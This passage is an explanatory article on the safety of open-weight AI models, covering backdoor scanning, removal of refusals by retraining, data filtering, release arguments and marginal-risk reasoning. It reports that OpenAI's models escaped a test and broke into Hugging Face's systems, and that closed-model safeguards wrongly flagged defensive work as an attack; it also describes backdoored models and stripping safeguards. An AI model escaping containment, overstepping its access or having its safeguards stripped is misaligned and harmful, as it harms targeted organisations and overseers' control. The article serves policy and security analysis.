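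A user in that position can look for the backdoor itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner for open-weight models. It relies partly on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, according to Xakep's *В Microsoft создали сканер для обнаружения бэкдоров в LLM* (2026). The scanner extracts memorised text, looks for suspicious phrases and checks how the model reacts to them. It works best on backdoors with a predictable result, so it might well find one like ProjectDiscovery's, but it can miss subtler ones. A clean scan therefore makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out. It is also sensible to give a coding model access only to the passwords it needs.

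### Do the safeguards survive?

OpenAI's test showed how easily an attacker can remove a model's refusals, and most people don't have to do this themselves. ProjectDiscovery notes that download sites offer versions of most popular open models, including gpt-oss, with the refusals already removed. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless".

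That is fair for a determined attacker, but the safeguards still do some good for ordinary users, since most people run a model as they find it. A company can also lose the safeguards by accident. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance warns that compressing or fine-tuning a model may weaken its protections without affecting its performance.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should be harder to undo, but OpenAI's results are discouraging. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, roughly halving several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After both models had similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology. A stricter filter might still work, since this one left about half of the data in those datasets.

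Few developers test for any of this as thoroughly as OpenAI did. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, covers how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed criteria, and most met none. The criteria are the researchers' own, so the other developers broke no rule, and an untested model is not necessarily dangerous. But for most open models, buyers and governments have little evidence of what the model could do if misused.

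### The arguments for and against release

The first benefit that supporters of open weights cite is research. Researchers can examine and alter the whole model, which a hosted service rarely allows. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss to make its written reasoning look good, partly so that outside researchers could study whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour.

Lower cost is a large part of the commercial case for open models. The bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 percent after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) also lists control over data and less dependence on a few foreign suppliers. An open model would also meet the needs of the ministry that could not accept an outsider switching off its model, because no outsider can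 switch off an open one.

Supporters of open release also make a security argument. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly classified its work as an attack. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, said in a joint letter that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* adds that people must be able to understand and secure the systems they depend on.

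The main argument against release is that it is irreversible. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open models become harder to control as they improve, because nobody can revoke or update the weights. NVIDIA replies that attackers can misuse closed models too. This is true, but it doesn't answer Amodei's point, because the developer of a closed model can act after discovering the misuse. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open ones.

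The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence for either side. The attacking models were closed, which shows that keeping weights secret doesn't prevent accidents. But OpenAI could change or withdraw the models afterwards.

Irreversibility matters little for a model that identifies flowers but much more for one that can attack a company network, because the developer has to be right about the risk on the day of release. The developer must also allow for better retraining methods that nobody has invented yet.

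### Marginal risk

Most arguments about a particular release depend on its marginal risk, which is the risk in a world with the release minus the risk in a world without it. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, releasing another may add very little risk.

OpenAI relied partly on this test, whose result can change quickly. SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better on biology than DeepSeek R1, then the most capable open model available for comparison. Before OpenAI had finished its review, two more Chinese models came out, which it found competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, even though the model was no safer.

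Now suppose that an expert scores 60 on some dangerous skill and the best open model scores 30. Developers agree that a release is acceptable if it adds no more than 4 points to what is already available. The first publishes a model that scores 34, the second uses that as its baseline and publishes one that scores 38, and so on. After eight releases the best open model scores:

30 + 8 × 4 = 62

The public now has an expert-level model, even though every developer can truthfully say that its own release added almost nothing. Wallace and colleagues warn about this possibility, and something similar could happen with real models. K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, and the developer of the next open model can use 32 percent as the baseline for comparison.

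One reply is to set an absolute limit as well, for example that nobody publishes a model that scores above 50. OpenAI did this with its "High" threshold. Such a limit works only until somebody ignores it, because a cautious developer who then holds back a similar model gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm.

A second reply is to fix the baseline for a period. If every developer has to compare its model with the best open model as of 1 January, the model that scores 38 fails the test that year, because the small steps add up to 8 points above the baseline. The second developer will object, correctly, that its model adds only 4 points to what people can already download.

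Defenders of the marginal test can argue that a developer controls only its own release, so it is sensible for it to ask what its own decision changes. That reasoning does not suit regulators, who set the rule for everyone and can ask what happens if all eight developers follow it.

Supporters of open release can argue that gradual progress gives defenders time to adapt. This is plausible for software, where a company can fix a flaw within days of a model finding it, but less convincing for biology, where a new vaccine or better screening may take years.

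Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports a British government finding that two leading open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company that published the weights of today's best closed model might therefore give attackers its hacking ability only a few months before an open model would. Those months could still be valuable to the people repairing vulnerable software.

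Test scores also don't measure everything a release adds. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few people can run it at home. If a later model matched its scores but ran on a single GPU, far more people could use it, yet a comparison of scores would show no marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out how easy a model is to run and retrain.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter release conditions for more capable models, with some weights perhaps available only to verified recipients. This would give developers an option between publishing weights and withholding them. Because the restricted weights would not be public, the developer would again need keys, contracts and a way to trace leaks, and would run the same risk of a leak as Meta did with LLaMA.
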